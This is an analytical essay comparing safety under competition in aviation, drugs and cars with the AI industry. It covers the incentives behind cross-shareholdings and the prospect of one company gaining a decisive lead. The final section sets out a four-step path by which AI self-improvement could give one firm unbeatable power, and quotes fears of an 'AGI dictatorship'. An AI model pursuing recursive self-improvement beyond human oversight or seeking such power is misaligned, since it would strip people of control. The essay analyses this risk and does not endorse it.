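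A later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 complicates this. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. Accidents became 7% less likely for every 10% by which results differed from the airline's profit goal. Airlines may therefore be most at risk when they are just short of a target and a small saving would be enough to reach it. Both studies concern profit, though, and competition is only one of the things that reduce it.

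The deregulation of 1978 is a more direct test. Until then, a federal board had controlled fares and routes. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviewed what happened to safety once airlines could compete on price. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86, and accident rates stayed close to their earlier downward trend. If airlines had neglected maintenance, accidents that began with equipment failure should have become more common, but their rate fell by 71%, compared with 54% for all accidents. One study of 42 jet engines found that airlines went longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but the engines shut down no more often.

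Most studies of total accidents found new airlines no worse than other airlines. Passengers on new airlines did face a higher risk of death, 1 in 870,000 flights against 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines, but only three of the 19 new airlines in that comparison had a fatal crash, and each had only one. Three decades later, Oster (2012) also concluded that safety had continued to improve after deregulation.

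Deregulation let airlines set their own prices and choose their routes, but they still had to follow safety rules. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1987) reported that Congress had left the FAA's role in safety unchanged, but also that the agency had let its standards go out of date. After the FAA tightened its requirements for small commuter airlines' pilots, training, maintenance and equipment in the late 1970s, the death rate among their passengers fell by more than half, which suggests how much those rules mattered.

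Customers and investors, by contrast, punish crashes only mildly. By one estimate that Rose collected, an airline's shares lost about 1.5% in the two days after a fatal crash. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, bookings on DC-10s fell by a third for two weeks but were nearly back to normal within eight weeks. The largest loss followed another DC-10 crash, in 1979, when the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in four days. It lost another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10, so much of the fall may have been a response to the regulator.

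### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing sold airlines an aircraft with a hidden danger, the 737 MAX, even though airlines know far more about aircraft than their passengers do and should be more likely to notice such a danger.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular short-haul jet with engines that used about 15% less fuel. Boeing was considering a new aircraft, which would have taken much longer to develop. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had long been loyal to Boeing, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Boeing kept part of the business by offering to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, and its board approved the plan the following month. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that pressure to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs.

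The new engines were larger, and Boeing had to mount them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down based on the reading from a single sensor. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training on the new model, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed it. Drawing attention to MCAS would have put that promise at risk. Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave the software out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

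The FAA might have caught the problem, but it had delegated many of its checks to Boeing employees. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that this practice is nearly universal in aircraft manufacturing. Regulators delegate because the people who design an aircraft understand it best, but those people also depend on the company for their careers. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, about four in ten of the employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure while doing these checks.

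The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta set off MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. FAA analysts then estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

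Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed the aircraft's two fatal crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the rules, which the staff took as evidence that the rules were at fault.

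Boeing had only one serious rival, so a race can become dangerous even with few companies. Boeing also didn't gain from its haste. US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the affair cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than a second sensor or some simulator training would have. Self-interest alone should have made the company more careful, but the prospect of a huge loss deters people only if they think it might happen.

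### Medicines

Patients are even less able to judge a drug than passengers are to judge an aircraft, and for a long time their doctors did little better. Thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957, caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. In 1962 Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The law also ended the automatic approval of drugs that the FDA had not objected to in time.

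The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that this law harmed patients more than it helped them. About 40 new drugs a year appeared in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year in the eight years after. Peltzman used the earlier figures to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and attributed the shortfall to it. He found little sign that the missing drugs were mainly useless ones. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their spending on medicines.

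The law may not explain the whole decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that drug research also became less productive in Britain, which did not yet require the same proof, though the fall was steeper in the United States. Peltzman also judged the value of drugs largely by how much doctors kept prescribing them. This works only if doctors soon discover which drugs are bad. If they can't, the market will not correct the mistake, and the case for the law is much stronger.

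Complaints about slow approvals led Congress in 1992 to set deadlines for the FDA's reviews, with fees from drug companies paying for extra staff. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA officials disputed some of the data. Drugs with difficult safety questions may also take longer to review, which could explain some of the difference. If the effect is real, it suggests that time pressure makes independent safety checks less reliable.

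The rivalry between Vioxx and Celebrex shows how long a danger can stay hidden even after approval. Both were arthritis painkillers meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Celebrex reached the American market at the start of 1999, and Merck's Vioxx followed a few months later. Both companies advertised directly to the public, and Merck spent about $160 million doing so for Vioxx in 2000 alone. In a trial of about 8,000 patients that year, those taking Vioxx had half as many serious stomach problems as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller, but 0.4% of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart and kept selling Vioxx until September 2004, when another trial, against a placebo, confirmed the danger.

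Doctors traced thalidomide's effects within a few years because the malformations it caused were so unusual. Heart attacks are common among the older people who take arthritis drugs, so no doctor could tell from a single patient that Vioxx was to blame. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle Vioxx lawsuits, about twice the drug's 2003 sales. Celebrex is still on the market, and a large trial published in 2016 found that at moderate doses it was no worse for the heart than naproxen or ibuprofen. Patients choosing between Vioxx and Celebrex in 2000 had no good way to know which was safer.

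### Cars

Ford introduced the Pinto in 1970 to compete with the Volkswagen Beetle and cheap Japanese imports. Lee Iacocca, who championed the car, wanted it to weigh less than 2,000 pounds and cost less than $2,000, and Ford developed it unusually fast. The fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, and cheap fixes existed. By 1977 the federal safety agency had linked 27 deaths to fires after such collisions, and in 1978 Ford recalled 1.5 million cars.

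Ford's notorious memorandum, which weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the value of the lives it would save, concerned fuel leaks when cars of any make rolled over, not the Pinto specifically. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz also pointed out in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars. The Pinto case may therefore reflect one company's ruthlessness less than a market in which buyers compared prices and had little information about crashes.

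That information became available in 1979, when the federal agency began publishing crash-test results, which it later turned into star ratings. Insurers added their own tests. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that they were well placed to do so because they profit when fewer people crash, they can share the cost of research, and buyers trust them more than manufacturers' claims about their own cars. Insurers estimate that a driver in a car with the top rating in one frontal test is 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in a car with the lowest. When insurers introduced a harder test in 2012, only three of the first eleven cars did well, and manufacturers redesigned their cars to pass it. Competition had begun to improve safety because buyers could now compare how safe cars were.

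However, the ratings compared how well cars protected the people inside, and one way to protect them is to make the car bigger. Michelle White estimated in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004) that for every fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes kill other people. This is close to a true security dilemma, but it is between drivers, who buy heavier cars to be safe from one another, rather than between the manufacturers who supply them.

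Customers may prefer a less careful company when the danger falls only on other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private inspection stations in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, but other people have to breathe the exhaust. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at a higher rate, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state capped their prices, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete.

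The race to build self-driving cars most resembles the AI race, partly because some of the companies thought their survival was at stake. In 2016 Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said in effect that if another company got a cheaper self-driving service running first, Uber would be finished. That December California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars, which had no permits, and Uber sent them to Arizona, where the rules were looser. The following year it cut the human operators in each car from two to one. In March 2018 one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking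 to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving, and the operator was looking at a phone.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was competing with Google's sister company Waymo to expand in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020 and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024, while Waymo continued to expand. Both programmes that ended were also losing a lot of money, so the crashes were not the only reason. But in each case the harm was immediate and captured on video, and nobody doubted whose car had done it.

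### Which AI dangers competition will reduce

Four features distinguish the cases where competition improved safety from those where it reduced it. The last two rows of the table show how these features apply to AI.

| Case | Could buyers see the danger? | Who got hurt? | Was the harm easy to trace? | Who stood behind the market? | Effect of competition on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines after 1978 | Hardly | Buyers | Crashes were, skimping was not | The FAA | No visible harm |
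| Boeing 737 MAX | No, even airlines missed it | The airlines' passengers and crews | Yes, after a crash | The FAA, relying on Boeing's staff | Harmful |
| Vioxx | No | Buyers | No | The FDA, and courts years later | Probably harmful |
| Crash protection for occupants | Yes, once ratings existed | Buyers | Yes | Federal agency, insurers and courts | Helpful |
| Emissions inspections | Buyers wanted leniency | Strangers | No | The state, through private stations | Harmful |
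| Self-driving tests | Partly | Mostly strangers | Yes | State agencies | Harmful until the states stepped in |
| Everyday AI errors | Usually | Mostly buyers | Yes | Courts | Probably helpful |
| Rare AI catastrophes | No | Mostly strangers | Sometimes | Courts, if the company can pay | Probably harmful |

Trout argues that competition encourages AI companies to fix everyday errors. Chatbots that invent facts annoy paying customers, and do so often enough for them to notice. A company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so all of them have good reason to work on it. Business customers can also test several models before choosing one, which makes these errors easier to compare than airline safety.

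Making models more reliable could bring a different danger. Trout thinks these accidents have stayed small partly because unreliable models do not get high-stakes work. Customers will give a more reliable model more important jobs, where its mistakes, though rarer, could do more damage.

Competition gives companies much less reason to guard against rare catastrophes. A company can't show customers that it has halved a tiny risk, and rivals can often use its safety research without paying for it. Trout cites several pieces of evidence that companies neglect these risks, including reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling superhuman AI. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.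 This evidence fits the pattern in aviation, where airlines had little commercial reason to be safer than their rivals, but it doesn't measure how much safety work competition has displaced.

Many of the people at risk from AI are not its customers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts ranked competition between developers among the five most severe, and gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if current practices continued. They thought AI users and the public were most exposed, while developers and governments were most responsible for prevention. These figures are opinions, but the mismatch resembles the one at the inspection stations. Some customers will want a model that refuses fewer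 requests, and a company that insists on refusing may lose them to a more permissive competitor.

Some AI harms will be as hard to trace to their source as a heart attack caused by Vioxx. If a model makes online fraud somewhat more common, few victims will learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model was used. An attack by an AI agent may leave records that lead back to one company, as the Cruise video did. Requiring companies to keep such records and report incidents would therefore give them a stronger reason to be careful, even if the rules didn't specify how to build the model.

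Financial pressure could make neglect worse. Trout draws on a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric, in which a firm takes less care if it is more likely to go bankrupt from poor profits than from an accident. Many AI start-ups are in that position, because they lose money and depend on investors who expect rapid growth. Rose's results for smaller airlines are consistent with the model. Madsen's results suggest that a company may also take less care when it is doing well but has a target to meet. This could matter for OpenAI and Anthropic, which ABC News described in September 2026 as heading for stock-market listings, though OpenAI had postponed its own until at least 2027.

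Courts could make up for some of this if AI companies can pay for the damage they cause. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover, and concluded in 2025 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, while many start-ups probably could not. Limited liability therefore matters less for the largest companies than simple models of it imply, at least for disasters of that size. But Boeing could afford its losses too, and that did not prevent the crashes. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

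No American agency certifies frontier models before release as the FAA certifies aircraft. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including offices and company laptops, which could help them see problems early. The history of delegated checks at Boeing and of New York's inspection stations suggests that it also matters who pays the inspectors and who can replace them. An evaluator may fear losing clients to a more lenient competitor, much as a garage may fear losing customers if it fails too many cars.

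Companies have some reason to care about accidents at their rivals. Savage cites a study from Taiwan in which a crash reduced demand for the airline involved by about 22% a month, for an average of two and a half months, and demand for other airlines by 5%. A disaster at one AI company could similarly turn the public against all of them. But each company would bear only part of that loss, and would rather its rivals paid to prevent it.

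Trout's remedy is to make the leading AI companies insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that they own jointly. That insurer could fund research that no company wants to pay for alone and insist on minimum precautions, much as car insurers did with crash tests. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has an interest in the proposal. An insurer of AI catastrophes would also have very few past accidents to learn from, whereas car insurers had millions.

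## Rivals that own shares in one another: relative and absolute gains

AI companies, unlike states, can own shares in one another. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers for Claude, and it owned 13.4% of Anthropic when the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. If Claude takes a customer from Gemini, Google recovers a small part of the loss through its shares. That should soften the rivalry if companies care about absolute gains, meaning improvements on their own earlier positions, but it should matter much less if they mainly want to stay ahead of each other.

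### Who owns what

The latest figures for Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic come from its final prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before its shares are sold to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including about $10 billion at the time of the offering. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies had together bought $26.0 billion of shares alongside the public sale. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion of this, which leaves at most $6 billion for Microsoft.

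The same investors also own parts of Anthropic's rivals. The figure for Google's stake in SpaceX, which now owns xAI, comes from Fortune (2026). The figures for OpenAI come from the companies' announcements. Microsoft's percentage is probably lower now because OpenAI has since sold new shares.

| Investor | Shares in Anthropic | Shares in its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, worth about $161 billion at the offering price | Up to $50 billion promised to OpenAI in February 2026 |
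| Google | 13.4%, worth about $147 billion | About 6% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, shortly before it absorbed xAI |
| Nvidia | $10 billion committed in November 2026, on top of up to $10 billion promised a year earlier | $30 billion promised to OpenAI in February 2026 |
| Microsoft | At most $6 billion bought in November 2026, on top of up to $5 billion promised a year earlier | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 |

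Much of the money goes back to the investors. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, even if it does not use all the computing it has ordered. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

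### When a state refuses a good deal

In the 1980s political scientists disagreed about why states turn down agreements that would benefit them. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that a state also looks at how much its partner gains, because the partner may one day use that advantage against it. Grieco put this into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and U is how much the state values the deal. The coefficient k measures how much the state minds a gap between V and W. Grieco thought k was higher when the partner was an old adversary but never fell to zero, even between allies.

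Suppose company A sells computing to company B, which uses it to build a better model. A gains 10 from the deal and B gains 14. If A cares only about absolute gains, it accepts the deal. In Grieco's formula, the deal is worth 10 − 4k to A, so A refuses if k is more than 2.5.

Now suppose that A's owners also hold 14% of B, roughly Google's share of Anthropic. They receive part of B's gain too, so the deal is worth 10 + 0.14 × 14 = 11.96 to them. How much this reduces the rivalry depends on whether A wants more money than B or a better model. If A wants more money, the gap almost disappears, because A's owners get 11.96 and B's other owners get 12.04. A would refuse only if k exceeded about 150. If A wants a better model, the shares make little difference. B's model improves as much as before, so the gap is still 4, and A refuses once k passes 2.99.

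*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout 1992) pointed out that Grieco had neglected what happens if a state refuses to cooperate. A state may resent an ally that gains far more from an alliance, but it will still join if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. The same applies to selling computing. If A turns B away, B may buy from someone else and gain, say, 12. A would then earn nothing and still fall 12 behind. For any positive k, that is worse for A than selling to B. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and Google, so Google's refusal would hold it back only if other suppliers could not make up the difference.

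### More players, and the fear of a later attack

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) showed that relative gains matter most when there are only two players. Suppose a third company, C, takes no part in the deal and gains nothing. If A compares its gain of 10 with its rivals' average gain, which is now 7, it comes out ahead, so the deal is attractive however much A cares about rank. If A refuses, B might make a deal with C and leave A behind both of them.

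The United States alone has five frontier companies, so by this reasoning concern about rank should rarely stop them from doing business with one another. The deals between Google and Anthropic fit this prediction. But a company obsessed with one rival is back in the two-player case, and one that wants to be first will not be satisfied with beating the average. Having more companies also makes the race more dangerous in the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, even though it makes rivals more willing to trade.

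Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained why k is high or low by the situation that states are in, without assuming that they care about rank for its own sake. In Powell's model, a state worries about a partner's larger gain when the partner could later use it to attack without losing much itself. Suppose that A cares only about its own total. A deal would give A 10, but it would also give B an advantage that would let it take 12 from A by attacking. If B would lose 5 in the attack, it will attack and leave A with −2, so A should refuse the deal. If B would lose 15, it will leave A alone, and A can safely accept.

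The political scientist Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, compares this with how economists think about firms. They assume a firm tries to maximise its profit whether it is a monopoly or has many competitors, and they explain differences in its behaviour by the market it is in. For AI companies, this means asking what the leading company could do to the others.

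The law forbids companies from physically attacking rivals, but a company could undercut a rival's prices, hire away its staff or stop supplying it. Google could do more to Anthropic in these ways than Anthropic could do to Google. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested".

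Owning part of Anthropic makes such an attack more expensive for Google. If Google halved Anthropic's value, it would lose about $73 billion on its stake and endanger the $121 billion that Anthropic has promised to pay it. This is probably the most useful restraint the shares provide, though it does little to protect Google from Anthropic. The restraint might also fail if one company gained a lead that no rival could close, because the leader would then have much less to lose by ruining the others.

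### Whether shared owners weaken competition

Economists have studied a similar question about common ownership, where the same investors hold stakes in competing firms. When a company takes a customer from a rival, its owners normally keep the whole benefit. If they also own 14% of the rival, they lose 14 cents for every dollar of profit the rival loses, so they have slightly less reason to compete. If they owned equal shares of both firms, they would gain nothing by moving a customer from one to the other unless the customer became more profitable.

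Many large companies have owners in common, because index funds buy shares in nearly all of them. Vanguard and BlackRock, which run the biggest such funds, are among the largest shareholders of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta. Researchers disagree about whether common ownership changes how companies behave, and their best-known dispute concerns American airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that it raised fares by 3–7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the evidence and found no such effect. They concluded that the link with fares came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership.

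It is also unclear how a fund that owns 7% of an airline would influence the airline's ticket prices. The fund does not set them, and the people who do may not know which other airlines it has shares in. One suggestion is that such funds put less pressure on managers to beat their rivals, for example by approving pay that depends less on performance.

Competition between drug start-ups is closer to the AI race. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) studied venture capital firms that had invested in competing start-ups. When one start-up made progress, these investors tended to hold back money from the one that was behind, and the lagging start-up was more likely to drop its project. Shared owners can therefore reduce the number of competitors in a race. But venture capital firms often sit on the boards of the companies they fund, and a small start-up cannot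 easily continue without their money.

Google and Amazon have no such control over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed just before the offering, the kind of shares they hold carry almost no voting rights. A company set up by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects most of the directors. The shares may therefore affect how Google treats Anthropic, but they give Anthropic no reason to compete less hard with Google.

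Even the effect on Google should be weak. Considering only its shares, Google would gain by leaving a customer to Anthropic only if Anthropic's profit from that customer were more than seven times what Google's would be. The shares should also add little to Google's incentive to invest in safety. An investor that owned every laboratory would take into account all the damage a disaster did to the industry, but a company that owned an eighth of one competitor would take into account only slightly more than if it held no shares in rivals.

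### Why AI companies still care about rank

A company that ranks above its rivals can raise money more cheaply. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. In May they valued it at $965 billion, and it raised $65 billion by selling about 7% of the company. At the February valuation, it would have had to sell about 17% to raise the same sum. A company that investors think is winning can therefore buy more computing while giving up less ownership, which helps it stay ahead. Investors may also be valuing the growth of the whole industry, but they do compare the companies. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, when several of its models were unpopular and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's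 revenue still grew by 45% in those three months, which is fast by an absolute standard, but Mowshowitz said this was not good growth.

Stock offerings add to the pressure on companies to look like winners. Two months before Anthropic sold its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) thought that Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to commercial ambition, because Anthropic did not delay the sale. Now that the shares trade every day, investors can quickly sell them if Anthropic falls behind. OpenAI's offering is still to come.

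Computing contracts make second place more dangerous. A company that loses customers can normally cut its costs, but Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a combined $231 billion or more even if demand for Claude collapses. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering, which raised about $118 billion more, so it is relying on future revenue to pay for most of these commitments. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as an admission that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

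Companies also compete for a small number of researchers. Karpf writes that Anthropic's competitors are making top engineers eight- or nine-figure offers. People with such offers can afford to choose the company where they expect to do the most important work, so a company that falls behind may have to pay more to keep the staff it needs to catch up.

The last reason is personal. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, fell out with its other leaders and later sued it, while Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor. Those founders control Anthropic, and Musk controls SpaceX, so investors who would prefer peace have little power to insist on it. In an ordinary company, shareholders might not let a leader spend their money on an old quarrel. If a founder thinks a particular rival can't be trusted with powerful AI, a share of that rival's profits would do little to make up for losing to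 it.

### What the investors want, and the risk of giving them more power

Owning shares in rivals reduces enmity, in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, so a company needs less trust before it holds back. Google would rather win the race itself, but it would still gain something if Anthropic won, because it owns shares in Anthropic.

However, Google also earns money when Anthropic speeds up, because Anthropic is a large customer for its computing. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Google's profit also depends on the value of its shares in other companies. According to Fortune, Alphabet recorded $99 billion of gains on such holdings in the second quarter, mostly from Anthropic and SpaceX. In the third quarter it recorded a loss of $8.66 billion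 on its shareholdings, which helped to reduce its profit. Such an investor would probably welcome fewer price cuts, but a pause in training larger models could hurt its sales and the value of its shareholdings. Nvidia has even more reason to want the race to continue, since it sells chips to most of the competitors.

Regulators have worried about these investments for a different reason. Lina Khan opened an inquiry into them as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce American competition law. In November 2026 she said that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had concerned regulators. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's computing, control an important route to its customers and sell competing models. Anthropic acknowledges that they can see its prices and commercial terms, and that what they learn about its operations could help their own competing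 products. A security dilemma eases when rivals know more about each other, but this information flows mainly one way and could help the cloud companies weaken Anthropic or keep prices high.

If investors had more control, a company with large voting stakes in several laboratories could order all of them to slow down. That might reduce the danger more than non-voting shares do. But the same investor could also order them to raise prices, hide a safety finding or deny computing power to a new competitor, and the public would have no say in these decisions.

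## The prospect of a lead that no rival can close

A company that loses customers this year can normally try to win them back next year, but not if a rival has gained a decisive advantage. Owning a few of the rival's shares would do little to make up for that loss. Anyone who expects a company to gain such an advantage will see the companies as competing for power, with sales mainly a way to fund that competition.

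### From a small lead to a decisive one

The argument that one company could gain a decisive advantage has four steps, and each needs something different to be true.

1. AI systems take over AI research. They must do the whole job, including choosing what to try and noticing when a result is wrong, because any part that still needs people will hold up the rest.
2. A small lead compounds. Better systems must speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down, and they must not run short of chips. Rivals must also be unable to close the gap by copying.
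3. The leader turns better AI into economic, cyber or military superiority. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider what this would take for a state. The jump in military capability would have to be very sudden, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence.
4. Rivals can no longer catch up, and the law can't protect them. The leader must be willing to use its superiority against them, and its government must agree to this, fail to notice it or be too weak to prevent it.

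If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6%. Nobody knows the real figures, but a company might well keep racing to avoid even a 6% chance of being permanently at a rival's mercy.

The effect of compounding can be seen in two companies that follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability, on some scale, doubles every 12 months for both, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If progress instead speeds up as capability grows, the leader's last doubling might have taken 12 months and its next four might take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. The follower goes through the same stages six months later.

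| Months from now | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage | Advantage under steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 9 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 10.5 | 8 | 1.7 | 4.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 11.25 | 16 | 1.8 | 8.7 times | 1.4 times |

By month 12 this pattern would make the leader infinitely capable, so progress has to slow before then. If it stopped at 16 because the chips ran out, the follower would reach the same level six months after the leader and the gap would vanish. However large the gap in capability becomes, the follower is never more than six months behind. Such a lead is therefore decisive only if the leader uses those six months to stop the follower from repeating its progress.

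A one-off speed-up would also make a short lead more valuable. If both companies' capabilities settled into doubling every three months, a leader that was still only six months ahead would stay four times as capable as the follower.

### What the founders feared

Some of the people who now run AI companies worried about a rival gaining an unbeatable lead before there was much of an industry. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". These emails became public through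 Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

By September 2017, OpenAI's founders had begun to fear one another as they negotiated over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to control. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". All three feared that Demis Hassabis might create one. Sutskever argued that it therefore made no sense to set up a company that gave Musk "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he didn't want to control the final system, but Sutskever and Brockman did not think they could rely on that. Jervis described the same commitment problem between states, but here it arose between partners in one organization.

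The emails are not a neutral record, because the parties to a lawsuit choose what to put before a court, and people bargaining over a company have reasons to accuse each other of wanting too much power. Still, Altman and Musk wrote the early messages in private, years before their legal dispute.

OpenAI's founders responded to one company's power by starting another. In 2023 Musk, who had left OpenAI's board five years earlier, started xAI. Each new company could look like a precaution to its founders and a threat to everyone else, as the British and German fleets did before 1914.

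Anthropic made a more commercial version of the argument to investors. According to TechCrunch, the company predicted in its 2023 fundraising pitch that whoever had the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. A company raising money has good reason to exaggerate the value of a lead. Dario Amodei has also written about military power, but held by governments. Katzke and Futerman quote his 2024 proposal that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

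Company leaders now talk about recursive self-improvement more as a danger. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", because researchers remain unsure whether AI systems will do what people intend. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published internal measurements of OpenAI's progress even though they would show competitors where the company stood, judging that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

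### Where companies most resemble states

The prospect of a decisive advantage creates most of the conditions for a security dilemma that ordinary competition lacks: survival is at stake, it helps to move first, and what one company does to protect itself endangers the others. In Powell's account, a partner's gains matter when the partner could later use them to attack with little loss to itself, and a company with a decisive advantage could do that. Even a company that did not want to dominate anyone would have a reason to race if it could not be sure that its rivals felt the same.

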